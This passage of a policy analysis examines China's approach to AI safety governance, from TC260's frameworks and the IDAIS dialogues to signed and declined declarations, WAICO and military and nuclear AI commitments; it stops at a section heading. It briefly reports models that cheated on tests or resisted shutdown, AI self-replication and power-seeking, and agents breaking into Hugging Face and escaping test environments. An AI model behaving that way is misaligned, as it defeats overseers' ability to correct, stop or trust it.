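TC260 has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. In the first, the committee already warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. According to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), the committee said it wrote the framework to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic programme launched in October 2023. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found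 that Version 2.0 showed growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. In that version, the committee also sorted risks into five grades, from low to extremely serious, according to how capable an AI system is, where people use it and on what scale (SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*).

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI may improve itself faster than people can foresee or control. It says that models already show signs of this and calls for vigilance. Preventing loss of control is one of the framework's five governing principles. However, the framework also calls promoting innovation the "first priority", so a company can cite it to justify moving fast.

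Much of version 3.0 concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, an appendix treats an agent rather like an employee. The organisation using it should give it an identity and only the permissions it needs, have a human approve high-risk actions, and cancel its credentials when retiring it. The drafters also discuss models that cheated on tests or resisted being switched off.

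Some of the framework's language is becoming firmer rules. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents. Developers must get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users must keep the final decision, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The government had also begun drafting a compulsory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse, Concordia AI's chief executive, said would be the first in the world.

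These rules deal with agents already in use. They would help if an agent started deleting a company's files, because someone would have to notice and be able to stop it. They are less relevant to a model that becomes dangerous during training, before customers use it. An April 2026 rule might cover this earlier stage. It was issued by the industry ministry and nine other bodies, and it told companies, universities and institutes to set up ethics committees to review AI projects (Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*). But a committee inside a company may hesitate to stop the company's most valuable project.

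### Did the dialogues shape these texts?

Zhang Ya-Qin, one of the IDAIS conveners, said in the announcement of the Venice meeting, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, that governments, "including China", had used the IDAIS statements as "a critical and credible source of references" in writing policies and regulations. He did not name a Chinese document, and as a convener he had an interest in making the claim.

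The Venice meeting ended on 8 September 2024, a day before TC260 published version 1.0 of its framework, so Zhang's claim would have to rest on the earlier statements from Oxford and Beijing. The Beijing red lines of March 2024 and version 1.0 both cover self-replication and the pursuit of power, which makes the red lines a plausible source. But China's standard on generative AI security had already mentioned self-replication that February, so the scientists and the standard-setters were probably drawing on the same international research.

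In 2021, two years before the first IDAIS meeting, China's science ministry issued a document on AI ethics that called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Xue Lan chaired the advisory body that published it, so he may have brought a Chinese idea to IDAIS as well as taking foreign ideas back to China.

Chinese officials may instead have written these rules for their own reasons. This explanation is more convincing for the rules on agents, because officials would have noticed the events that raised concern about agents without any dialogue. Early in 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate its user's computer, became a national concern in China and led the cybersecurity authorities to issue several warnings. In *AI Safety in China #26*, Concordia AI expected the episode to speed up standards already in preparation. Chinese officials were also watching events abroad.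 On 1 September 2026, less than two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a senior official at the internet regulator warned about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems.

Other parts of the framework also point to domestic priorities. According to OhmyNews, version 3.0 covers threats to ideological security and lists foreign export controls as a risk inherent in AI because they can cut off supplies. IDAIS signatories had not asked for either in their statements. CAICT gave loss of control only medium-to-low priority in its November 2025 report, according to Concordia AI, even though two CAICT staff had signed the IDAIS warning on the subject four months earlier.

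Xi's terms for AI risk also have a domestic source. When he spoke in July 2026 about losing control of AI, he distinguished between "inherent and secondary risks", as DigiChina noted. TC260 uses the same two categories, plus a third for the risks of particular uses. The Foreign Ministry used the pair again in September, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). If Chinese leaders took their language on AI risk from one document, it was more likely TC260's than a statement by scientists.

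Foreign research and the Chinese scientists who follow it probably put AI systems that copy themselves or seek power on the list of dangers. In 2024 no Chinese company had experienced either problem, and a regulator worried mainly about political content had little reason to write about them. Officials wrote firm rules for the items that matched problems they already had and left the others as warnings. The drafters of the company pledge were similarly selective, keeping Seoul's commitments on testing and transparency but dropping the duty to stop.

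The influence of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by Yoshua Bengio, is easier to trace. Zeng Yi and Zhang advised on the 2025 edition, and a member of Concordia AI's staff helped write it. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, the think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, cited the report in an essay on relations with the United States. The essay warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The essay is not binding, but Chinese security officials read the think tank's work. The report's 2026 edition in turn cites version 2.0 of TC260's framework and the 17 companies' pledge, China Daily reported. An idea that seems to reach Beijing from abroad may therefore have started in China.

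## The civilian AI declarations China has signed and declined

Since 2023 governments have also endorsed texts on AI safety, mostly at international summits and at the United Nations (UN). The table covers six prominent texts on civilian uses of AI. For a summit text, "yes" means the country is on the official list of supporters. The UN General Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote, so every member state counts as having joined them.

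| Date | Text | Convenor | China | US | UK | Strongest safety clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | UK | Yes | Yes | Yes | Frontier models could cause "catastrophic" harm, and their developers have a strong responsibility to test them |
| 21 March 2024 | UN resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | US | Yes | Yes | Yes | States should stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law |
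| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | South Korea and UK | No | Yes | Yes | Governments will work on thresholds for severe risks, including models that evade human oversight |
| 1 July 2024 | UN resolution on building AI capacity | China | Yes | Yes | Yes | Help for developing countries should serve "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI |
| 11 February 2025 | Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | France and India | Yes | No | No | AI should be safe and trustworthy; signatories note earlier voluntary commitments |
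| 21 February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | India | Yes | Yes | Yes | Secure, trustworthy and robust AI is "foundational to building trust" |

By this count, China has the same record as the United States and Britain, with each joining five texts and staying out of one. The United States and Britain declined to sign in Paris. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security, while US Vice-President JD Vance warned at the summit against excessive regulation. China declined in Seoul, where its representatives took part in the ministers' session, but the official list of 27 countries and the European Union (EU) does not include China.

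Three related texts also lack a Chinese signature, though Beijing had little or no chance to sign them. On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group of governments and AI companies agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. The day before the ministers met in Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU issued their own declaration in a session without China. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature, and the United States and Britain signed it. China had not taken part in the negotiations. "Declined" is therefore accurate only for the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which is the only clear refusal available for explaining what China will not sign.

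China's signatures have also become less informative, because the later texts require less of signatories. At Bletchley it accepted that frontier models could do catastrophic harm. In New Delhi it endorsed a declaration that contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". The declaration had 88 original supporters, made up of 86 countries and two international organisations, and three more countries joined later. The Indian government's release, carried by ThePrint, lists the United States, China and Britain among the supporters. Only one of the declaration's seven themes is secure and trusted AI, according to Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026*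 (2026), and the others include economic growth, science and wider access to AI resources.

China was one of more than 120 co-sponsors of the American resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly in March 2024, according to *The State of AI Safety in China*. The resolution encourages testing and evaluation, third-party reporting of misuse, and more sharing of information about risks. It also asks states to give up AI systems that they cannot operate in line with human rights law, a surprising request for China to sponsor given how its police use facial recognition. But the resolution is not binding, and each government decides for itself whether its systems comply.

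### The reasons Beijing gives

Chinese officials make similar points in different settings. At Bletchley, Vice-Minister Wu Zhaohui said that AI must remain under human control and that developing countries needed more of a say. In March 2024, Foreign Minister Wang Yi named three goals for AI: that it be a force for good, be safe and be governed fairly. He included human control, risk assessment and systems whose behaviour people can understand and predict under safety, and an international AI governance institution within the UN under fairness.

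Beijing also insists that safety must not come at the expense of development. The Global AI Governance Initiative, a copy of which China (2025) submitted to a UN commission, gives the two equal weight. In a July 2026 speech, Xi called for AI to remain under human control and opposed stretching the idea of national security to cover more of AI, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Beijing regards US export controls as the main example of this. A declaration that mentions only safety could support the American case for the controls, so China wants the same text to include development and equal access.

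China does not seem to have explained publicly why it did not join the Seoul statement. Premier Li Qiang arrived in Seoul four days later for a summit with South Korea and Japan, so a quarrel with the host is an unlikely reason. Beijing was also still talking to Washington about AI, as the Geneva meeting had taken place only eight days earlier. The best remaining evidence comes from comparing the texts and how governments wrote them.

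### Why Bletchley and not Seoul

China often says that it prefers the UN and other forums open to every country. Its support for both UN resolutions and the New Delhi Declaration fits this preference, but its signature at Bletchley does not, because only 28 countries and the EU signed there. Of those countries, 25 signed again in Seoul, so a preference for broad agreements does not explain why China signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul.

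Language on development is not enough to explain the difference either. The Bletchley signatories welcomed policies to help developing countries build their AI capacity, which China could cite at home and abroad. But the Seoul ministers also put inclusivity in the title of their statement, alongside safety and innovation. Such language probably makes a text easier for China to accept. The Chinese-led UN resolution is mostly about development, and even calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, a phrase Chinese diplomats can use against export controls. The United States still supported that resolution, after its diplomats negotiated over the wording.

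A better explanation is that China avoids texts that might lead to binding tests. None of the six texts contains such a test, but the Seoul statement came closest. The ministers agreed to work with companies and others to define the threshold at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards. Their examples included a model that helps terrorists make chemical or biological weapons and one that copies itself without permission. They hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. China signed the Paris statement, which contains no such thresholds.

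Zhipu, a Chinese company, promised in Seoul to set thresholds for its own models, which weakens this explanation. Beijing could easily have discouraged Zhipu if it had objected to thresholds on principle. Chinese standard-setters and state-backed researchers have since produced risk grades and red lines of their own. China is evidently willing to discuss thresholds but may be less willing to let foreign governments set them.

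The last possible explanation is whether China helped draft the text. At Seoul, the leaders had set the direction and agreed to link their AI safety institutes the day before the ministers met. By signing the ministers' statement, China would have endorsed a programme designed by a group it did not belong to. It had much more influence over the texts it joined at the UN, where Chinese diplomats could negotiate over the American resolution and wrote the first draft of their own. Before Paris, China had already issued a joint statement on AI with France, the host. Bletchley fits this explanation less well. Britain had invited China, but there is little public evidence of how far Chinese officials shaped the declaration.

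The last two explanations are hard to separate because the groups that produced the most specific testing plans also left China out. The American UN resolution comes closest to separating them. China took part in the negotiations and co-sponsored the resolution, which encouraged testing before release. This is only weak evidence that a seat in the negotiations matters more to China than the absence of tests, since a state can encourage testing without committing to it. Stronger evidence would require a text with real thresholds that Chinese officials had helped to write.

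### Outside the network of safety institutes

Several governments from the Seoul leaders' session launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They run joint tests, for example by putting the same questions to a model in several languages and comparing how often its safeguards fail. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

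China was not a founding member of the network, and as of early December 2026 there was no public sign that it had joined. Beijing has not publicly said that it wants to. China's Global AI Governance Initiative opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI, and Chinese officials could apply the phrase to a network of mostly American allies. Kenya's membership makes that charge only slightly less convincing.

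Membership would also raise practical problems. One of CnAISDA's member institutions, perhaps the Shanghai AI Laboratory, would have to do the testing. The existing members would worry about showing Chinese testers the questions they use to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack, because the same questions could show a developer which abilities to improve. Language tests carry less of this risk, so they would be a sensible place to begin. The two sides already meet without a formal tie, as at CnAISDA's 2026 workshop. These meetings let China learn about foreign methods but don't oblige its developers to use those methods.

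### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

China is much more comfortable with the UN's two new bodies, which deal only with civilian AI. UN members agreed in 2024 to create an independent scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and in August 2025 the General Assembly adopted the rules for both without a vote. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country. They review existing research and publish a yearly report, in which they must avoid telling governments what to do. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss AI policy, and the General Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026.

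China had called for both in its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, and two Chinese experts sit on the panel. By contrast, an American official told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI, and in February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

On 28 September 2026, a few days after Trump and Xi established their dialogue, a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for global AI governance. Guo replied that China wanted the UN to be the main channel but was also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

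This support carries little risk for China. Neither UN body can inspect a laboratory, set a threshold or delay a model. China also has many supporters among the UN's 193 members, most of them developing countries that share its interest in cheaper access to AI. The panel cannot make any government act on its findings, but it could still be useful for safety, because a finding about loss of control would be harder for Beijing to dismiss if it came from experts whom Chinese officials accept than if it came from a Western institute.

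### China's own initiatives

Besides supporting UN bodies, China has launched a series of its own initiatives. The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 was a statement of principles that no other government had to sign. It calls on states to respect each other's sovereignty when they supply AI abroad, and opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", Beijing's usual phrase for sanctions and export controls. On safety, it calls for testing AI systems according to their level of risk and for keeping AI under human control at all times.

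Li Qiang presented the 2025 action plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, three days after the Trump administration published its own plan for winning the AI race. China's 13 points cover infrastructure, energy use, open-source software, data and training for developing countries. The point on safety is a call for timely risk assessment, a widely accepted safety framework, and ways to share information about threats and respond to emergencies. These ideas overlap with the IDAIS statements and the later incident channel. But the plan has no details of who should share what or by when, and no red lines.

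Two more documents followed at the 2026 conference, one on cooperation and development and one on ethics, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). China also promotes its ideas through regional groups. gmt8press (2025) reported that in September 2025 the members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic bloc that includes Russia and India, backed the UN's central role in AI and welcomed the Chinese-led resolution.

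### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The most ambitious of China's projects is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Li proposed in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reported that eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

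By November the agreement had 38 founding members, and China had been the first to ratify it, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. The Syrian news agency SANA reported that Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, put the number at about 50 in a speech to his country's Senate, though he may have been counting countries that had promised to join but not yet signed. The date the agreement took effect is also unclear. The Russian site Klerk.ru gives 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement and may have confused the two.

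Unlike the summit declarations, the agreement is a treaty, but its known content includes little on safety. The organisation is meant to keep AI development "beneficial, safe and fair", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists aims including wider access to AI technology and services and the promotion of safe and ethical AI. Klerk.ru adds that members will share experience, coordinate national strategies, run joint research and use AI in industry and medicine. None of these accounts mentions a duty to test models, report incidents or hold back a dangerous release, so ratification would apparently leave Chinese developers' obligations unchanged.

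The first meeting did little to change this. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reported that members had gathered in Beijing, where Iran's representatives proposed a department for AI ethics. An Iranian official said some members liked the idea. The Iranians also demanded affordable access to computing power, criticised sanctions and condemned the military use of AI by the United States and Israel. It is understandable that Iran raised these subjects, but meetings spent on them will leave less time for technical safety. Dar expected the governing council to hold its first meeting in mid-December.

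### A contribution to safety or a rival to Western rules

Supporters see WAICO as a way to include countries that have had little say so far. Xi called it China's response to the Global South, a loose name for developing countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and said the next day that "every nation needs a seat at the table", quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), from Tsinghua's security centre, presents both the places and WAICO as steps towards fairer governance.

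This approach can be defended on safety grounds, although Chinese officials seldom make the argument explicitly. A hospital or power company in Tanzania can download a powerful open-weight model as easily as one in Japan, but Tanzania has no institute in the international network to test the model or warn of its flaws. WAICO would help fill that gap if it taught officials there how to run such tests. The strength of this argument depends on what the 5,000 courses teach. A course on adapting Chinese models for local businesses would help development but do little for safety.

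Critics see WAICO as an attempt to write the rules in a forum that China dominates. No country from the EU or the Group of Seven (G7), the club of large rich democracies, had signed when The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* appeared after the September summit. The article argues that WAICO can shape how the world uses AI without formal authority. For instance, if a member government trained its officials in Shanghai, bought Chinese models and then adopted the technical standards those models already meet, Chinese rules would spread without any vote. Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, writes that becoming the world's norm-setter for AI would be "no small feat".

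Some Chinese commentators also describe AI governance as a contest. One columnist quoted by Asia Times (2026) accused Washington of using the bilateral talks to push through global rules that would leave other countries permanently behind, and said China only wanted a fairer voice. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* contrasts a Chinese path, based on WAICO and open-source models, with an American one based on export controls. On this view, WAICO is a response to an existing rival system.

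WAICO's status is awkward for Beijing. In 2024 Wang Yi wanted an international institution under the UN, and Chinese officials still call the UN the main channel. Yet Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as independent and outside the UN system. Guterres's presence softened the contradiction, and he called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. The most likely reason for the change is speed. At the UN, China would have needed support from governments that distrust it, and American opposition might have delayed the project for years, while in Shanghai it could start with friendly governments.

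The charge that WAICO is exclusive is weaker. Its agreement sets no political conditions for membership, according to Tehran Times, and China invited the European Commission to join, according to the Azerbaijani outlet Zerkalo.az, which cited the Brussels news service Rapporteur. By then the EU had joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI supply chains. By comparison, China was not among the ten founding members of the network of safety institutes. Western governments could join WAICO even if it is a rival venue, though its host, headquarters and first draft were all Chinese.

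On the evidence up to early December 2026, WAICO is mainly a development organisation with safety among its aims. The critics are right that it could spread Chinese standards, but it had not published any of its own by then. Its supporters can't yet point to a safety measure that exists because of it. A common testing method that Chinese developers had to follow at home would be strong evidence for the supporters' view. The critics' view would be supported by a standard that favoured Chinese suppliers and did not cover dangerous capabilities.

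## Commitments on military AI and nuclear weapons

The declarations on civilian AI mostly leave out armed forces, and Beijing has been slower to make promises about its own military. Its clearest published promise to the United States on military AI is one sentence about nuclear weapons. A second, wider understanding is known only from an American official's account.

### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner", a weaker statement because any government could claim to be doing this already. The official Chinese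 summary included the same point about nuclear weapons, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024).

The United States had wanted such a promise for some time. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly invited China and Russia to make a similar commitment. China suspended formal arms control talks with the United States that July over American arms sales to Taiwan, so the two countries could not negotiate the promise there.

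Diplomats evidently settled the Lima wording before the presidents met, but little is public about the negotiations. In the White House's *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter asked Sullivan, Biden's adviser, whether Beijing had changed its position. He replied only that the two countries had not had this agreement at Woodside a year earlier and now did. He called it a basic principle to build on and said he had no assurance that Trump's administration would carry it out.

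The Lima sentence clearly applies to only one step in a longer process, the leader's decision. Before that decision, sensors scan for incoming missiles, officers and software judge whether a signal is real, and staff set out possible responses. Afterward, crews carry out the order. An AI system could wrongly report an attack and recommend a counterstrike, and a leader who accepted the advice with only minutes to decide would arguably have kept the promise.

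A false alarm in September 1983 shows why the steps before a launch decision matter. A Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the system was wrong. Petrov had no power to launch anything, so a government that replaced him with an AI model would not obviously breach the Lima sentence. It would probably breach the Western promise of 2022, because Petrov's job was to inform the decision. The Pentagon believes that China is moving towards launching its missiles on warning of an attack, which would leave Chinese leaders very little time to check whether a warning was real.

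### The Shenzhen understanding

The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in November 2026 seems much wider, but its terms are uncertain. Bessent described it in three ways in one television interview quoted by The Straits Times. He said first that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and finally that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved".

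If an officer sent a swarm of drones into the Taiwan Strait and the drones chose their own targets, the officer's order to launch would satisfy the third version, but the first would require a person to take part in each choice. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since an officer who approves 50 targets in a minute without examining them is still involved.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone defines which decisions humans must make. He also said that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its opponents. Human checks take time, so a serious version of the understanding would partly defeat that purpose.

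The Chinese account is vaguer and commits Beijing to less. Global Times, following Xinhua, presents the call for human control as Xi's own appeal rather than an agreement between the two presidents. The American account comes from Bessent, who leads on relations with China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He commands no forces, and the Pentagon would have to carry out the promise.

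Lack of time does not explain the missing text very well. On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin of Russia agreed on a four-point declaration, which all three governments published in similar versions and which promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). None of the four points concerned AI, although the Lima sentence would have fitted easily beside the one on nuclear risk and would have brought in Russia. Most likely, Trump and Xi both spoke in favour of human control, and Bessent later described what they said in sharper terms.

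### Wider military texts

China has had several chances to join broader commitments. Its choices look less unusual beside those of the United States.

| Date | Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | "Call to Action", The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| November 2023 | US-led Political Declaration | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| September 2024 | "Blueprint for Action", Seoul | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
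| December 2025 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons | Abstained | Against |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on AI in nuclear command | Abstained | Against |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on military AI | Probably in favour | Against |
| February 2026 | "Pathways to Action", A Coruña | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña texts were produced at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. The Hague text was a general appeal for responsible use. The Seoul text was more specific and included a clause on nuclear weapons worded almost the same as the Western promise of 2022. More than 60 countries endorsed the Seoul text, but China did not. Its Foreign Ministry said only that the Chinese delegation had explained China's principles and that China remained open to cooperation.

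Two months later in Lima, Xi accepted a sentence on nuclear weapons that did not include the words "informing and executing". Those words may have contributed to China's decision not to endorse the Seoul text, but they can't be the whole explanation. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from a Singaporean research school, reports that the A Coruña text omits human control over nuclear use altogether and that China still did not endorse it.

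Under the A Coruña declaration, armed forces should assess the risks of a system before using it in operations and document how they reach decisions when they use automated weapons, according to heise online's *Artificial Intelligence*. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 of the 85 attending countries as supporters. Some delegates blamed tension between the United States and its European allies for the reluctance to sign, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). That tension may explain some other countries' absence from the list better than it explains China's.

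The United States published the first version of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and the final version that November. More than 50 countries have endorsed it. They undertake to review the legality of military AI, test it rigorously, have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. China did not endorse the final version, plausibly because the United States wrote the text and then invited others to sign it. China had already argued for human control of weapons in a 2021 position paper and had little reason to adopt an American version. The nuclear clause in the first version can't explain China's decision, because American officials removed it before publishing the final one.

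### China's votes and its definition of autonomous weapons

China usually abstains from United Nations votes on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. It abstained in committee in 2023, when 164 states voted in favour, according to the United Nations, and again in 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). The 2025 vote was 164 to 6, with China among seven abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. These resolutions mainly encourage more discussion, so China did not avoid any obligation by abstaining.

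Chinese diplomats say they want a treaty against "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. In papers submitted to weapons talks in Geneva in 2018 and 2022, they gave such weapons five features:

- The weapon carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in its mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and injures regardless of the conditions and the target.
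- It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

On the usual reading, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. Critics say hardly any commander would want such a weapon, since it could attack its own side and nobody could recall it. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks. A drone that hunts people by itself would fall outside the definition if its operator could recall it. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, described China's position as "strategic ambiguity" in 2018, just after China backed a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them.

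The Chinese position has some substance, because the 2022 paper requires weapons outside the ban to stay under human control, comply with the law of war and allow a commander to suspend them at any time. A drone that kept attacking after jamming cut its link to its operator could violate these requirements. But China proposes only to regulate such weapons, and much would depend on whether the rules were national or international.

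The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any member can block a decision. China has preferred this forum to the General Assembly, where a majority can outvote it. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the convention's 128 members agreed in September 2026 on a text defining these weapons but had not yet made it public. If the text covers weapons that people can still switch off, China has accepted a broader definition than its own.

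On 21 November, two days after the Shenzhen meeting, the members agreed to work towards an accord by 2028 but did not settle whether it would be binding. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents of binding rules, and does not mention China. Beijing can support a binding treaty without giving up much, as long as the treaty defines autonomous weapons narrowly.

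The vote on nuclear command is better evidence about the Lima promise. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. This demand covers much more than the final decision to use the weapons. China, India and Pakistan were not among the nine opponents, according to RSIS (2026), but no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

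China's abstention fits the view that it accepts a human making the final decision but does not want outsiders to set rules for the whole system. However, Britain, France and the United States voted against the resolution despite their own broad promise of human control in 2022. A government may therefore keep humans in control and still oppose a General Assembly demand that it do so.

China probably voted for that day's general resolution on military AI, since it is not listed among the opponents or abstentions. The United States opposed the resolution, warning of a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In these votes, China was closer to the majority than the United States was.

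### Why the nuclear promise was easier

The Lima sentence required very little of either side. Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI, so neither government had to cancel a plan. China's leaders insist on party command of the army and keep the authority to launch for themselves, so they have their own reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war. Beijing has also long promised not to use nuclear weapons first.

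A similar rule would weaken conventional forces much more. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that must wait for human approval then becomes useless. Both the PLA and the American armed forces are buying drones in large numbers and want them to keep working without that link. Before the Woodside summit, the South China Morning Post reported that Biden and Xi were about to pledge to keep AI out of both nuclear control and autonomous weapons such as drones. If the report was right, the agreement they reached in Lima kept only the nuclear part.

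The Lima sentence also avoided arms reduction, the subject Beijing most dislikes in nuclear diplomacy, because it addressed who decides to use nuclear weapons and not how many warheads a country has. China rejects three-way talks on reducing nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

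The promise required little, but that was equally true at Woodside, so it does not explain the timing. Months of American pressure may have helped, and Beijing may have wanted to end the Biden years on a good note. Shenzhen does not show that the wider promise has become easy, because without a written text or an agreed meaning, that promise has not yet forced either military to give anything up.

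### Signs of compliance

China could break the Lima promise inside a command bunker, where no foreigner would see it. Beijing could make its promise more credible by writing human control into its published nuclear doctrine, as the United States did in 2022, and by naming the steps at which a person must act. Talks between the officers who run each side's early-warning systems would be even more useful, particularly if they explained how a person checks an alarm before it reaches the leader. Evidence that the Chinese military sought to buy software that can launch missiles automatically would make the promise less credible.

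Before they could apply the Shenzhen understanding, the two governments would have to agree on which operations are "major" and what a human must do in them. Experts in unofficial dialogues could draft these definitions. The UN's disarmament research institute reported that the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue was highlighted at a meeting at the A Coruña summit as an example of building confidence on military AI (UNIDIR, 2026). Once the definitions were agreed, each military could keep the kind of records that the A Coruña text calls for. With these records, if a Chinese drone hit an American ship, Beijing could say which officer had approved the drone's course and when.

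The US and Chinese militaries could include such a rule in the memorandum on preventing accidents that they have been working on. Beijing disclosed this work after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, but The Korea Times reports slow progress and disagreement within the US administration. A clause requiring a named person to answer for each uncrewed ship and aircraft would be modest, but it would give each side something to check after an accident.

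## Mistrust and verification

Such records matter because neither country takes the other's word on AI. Sarah Beran, who handled China policy on Biden's National Security Council, said in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that the fear of being held back makes AI one of the hardest subjects for the two countries to discuss. Verification lets a government rely less on trust, but each way of checking a promise also reveals some secrets.

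### Chinese fears of containment

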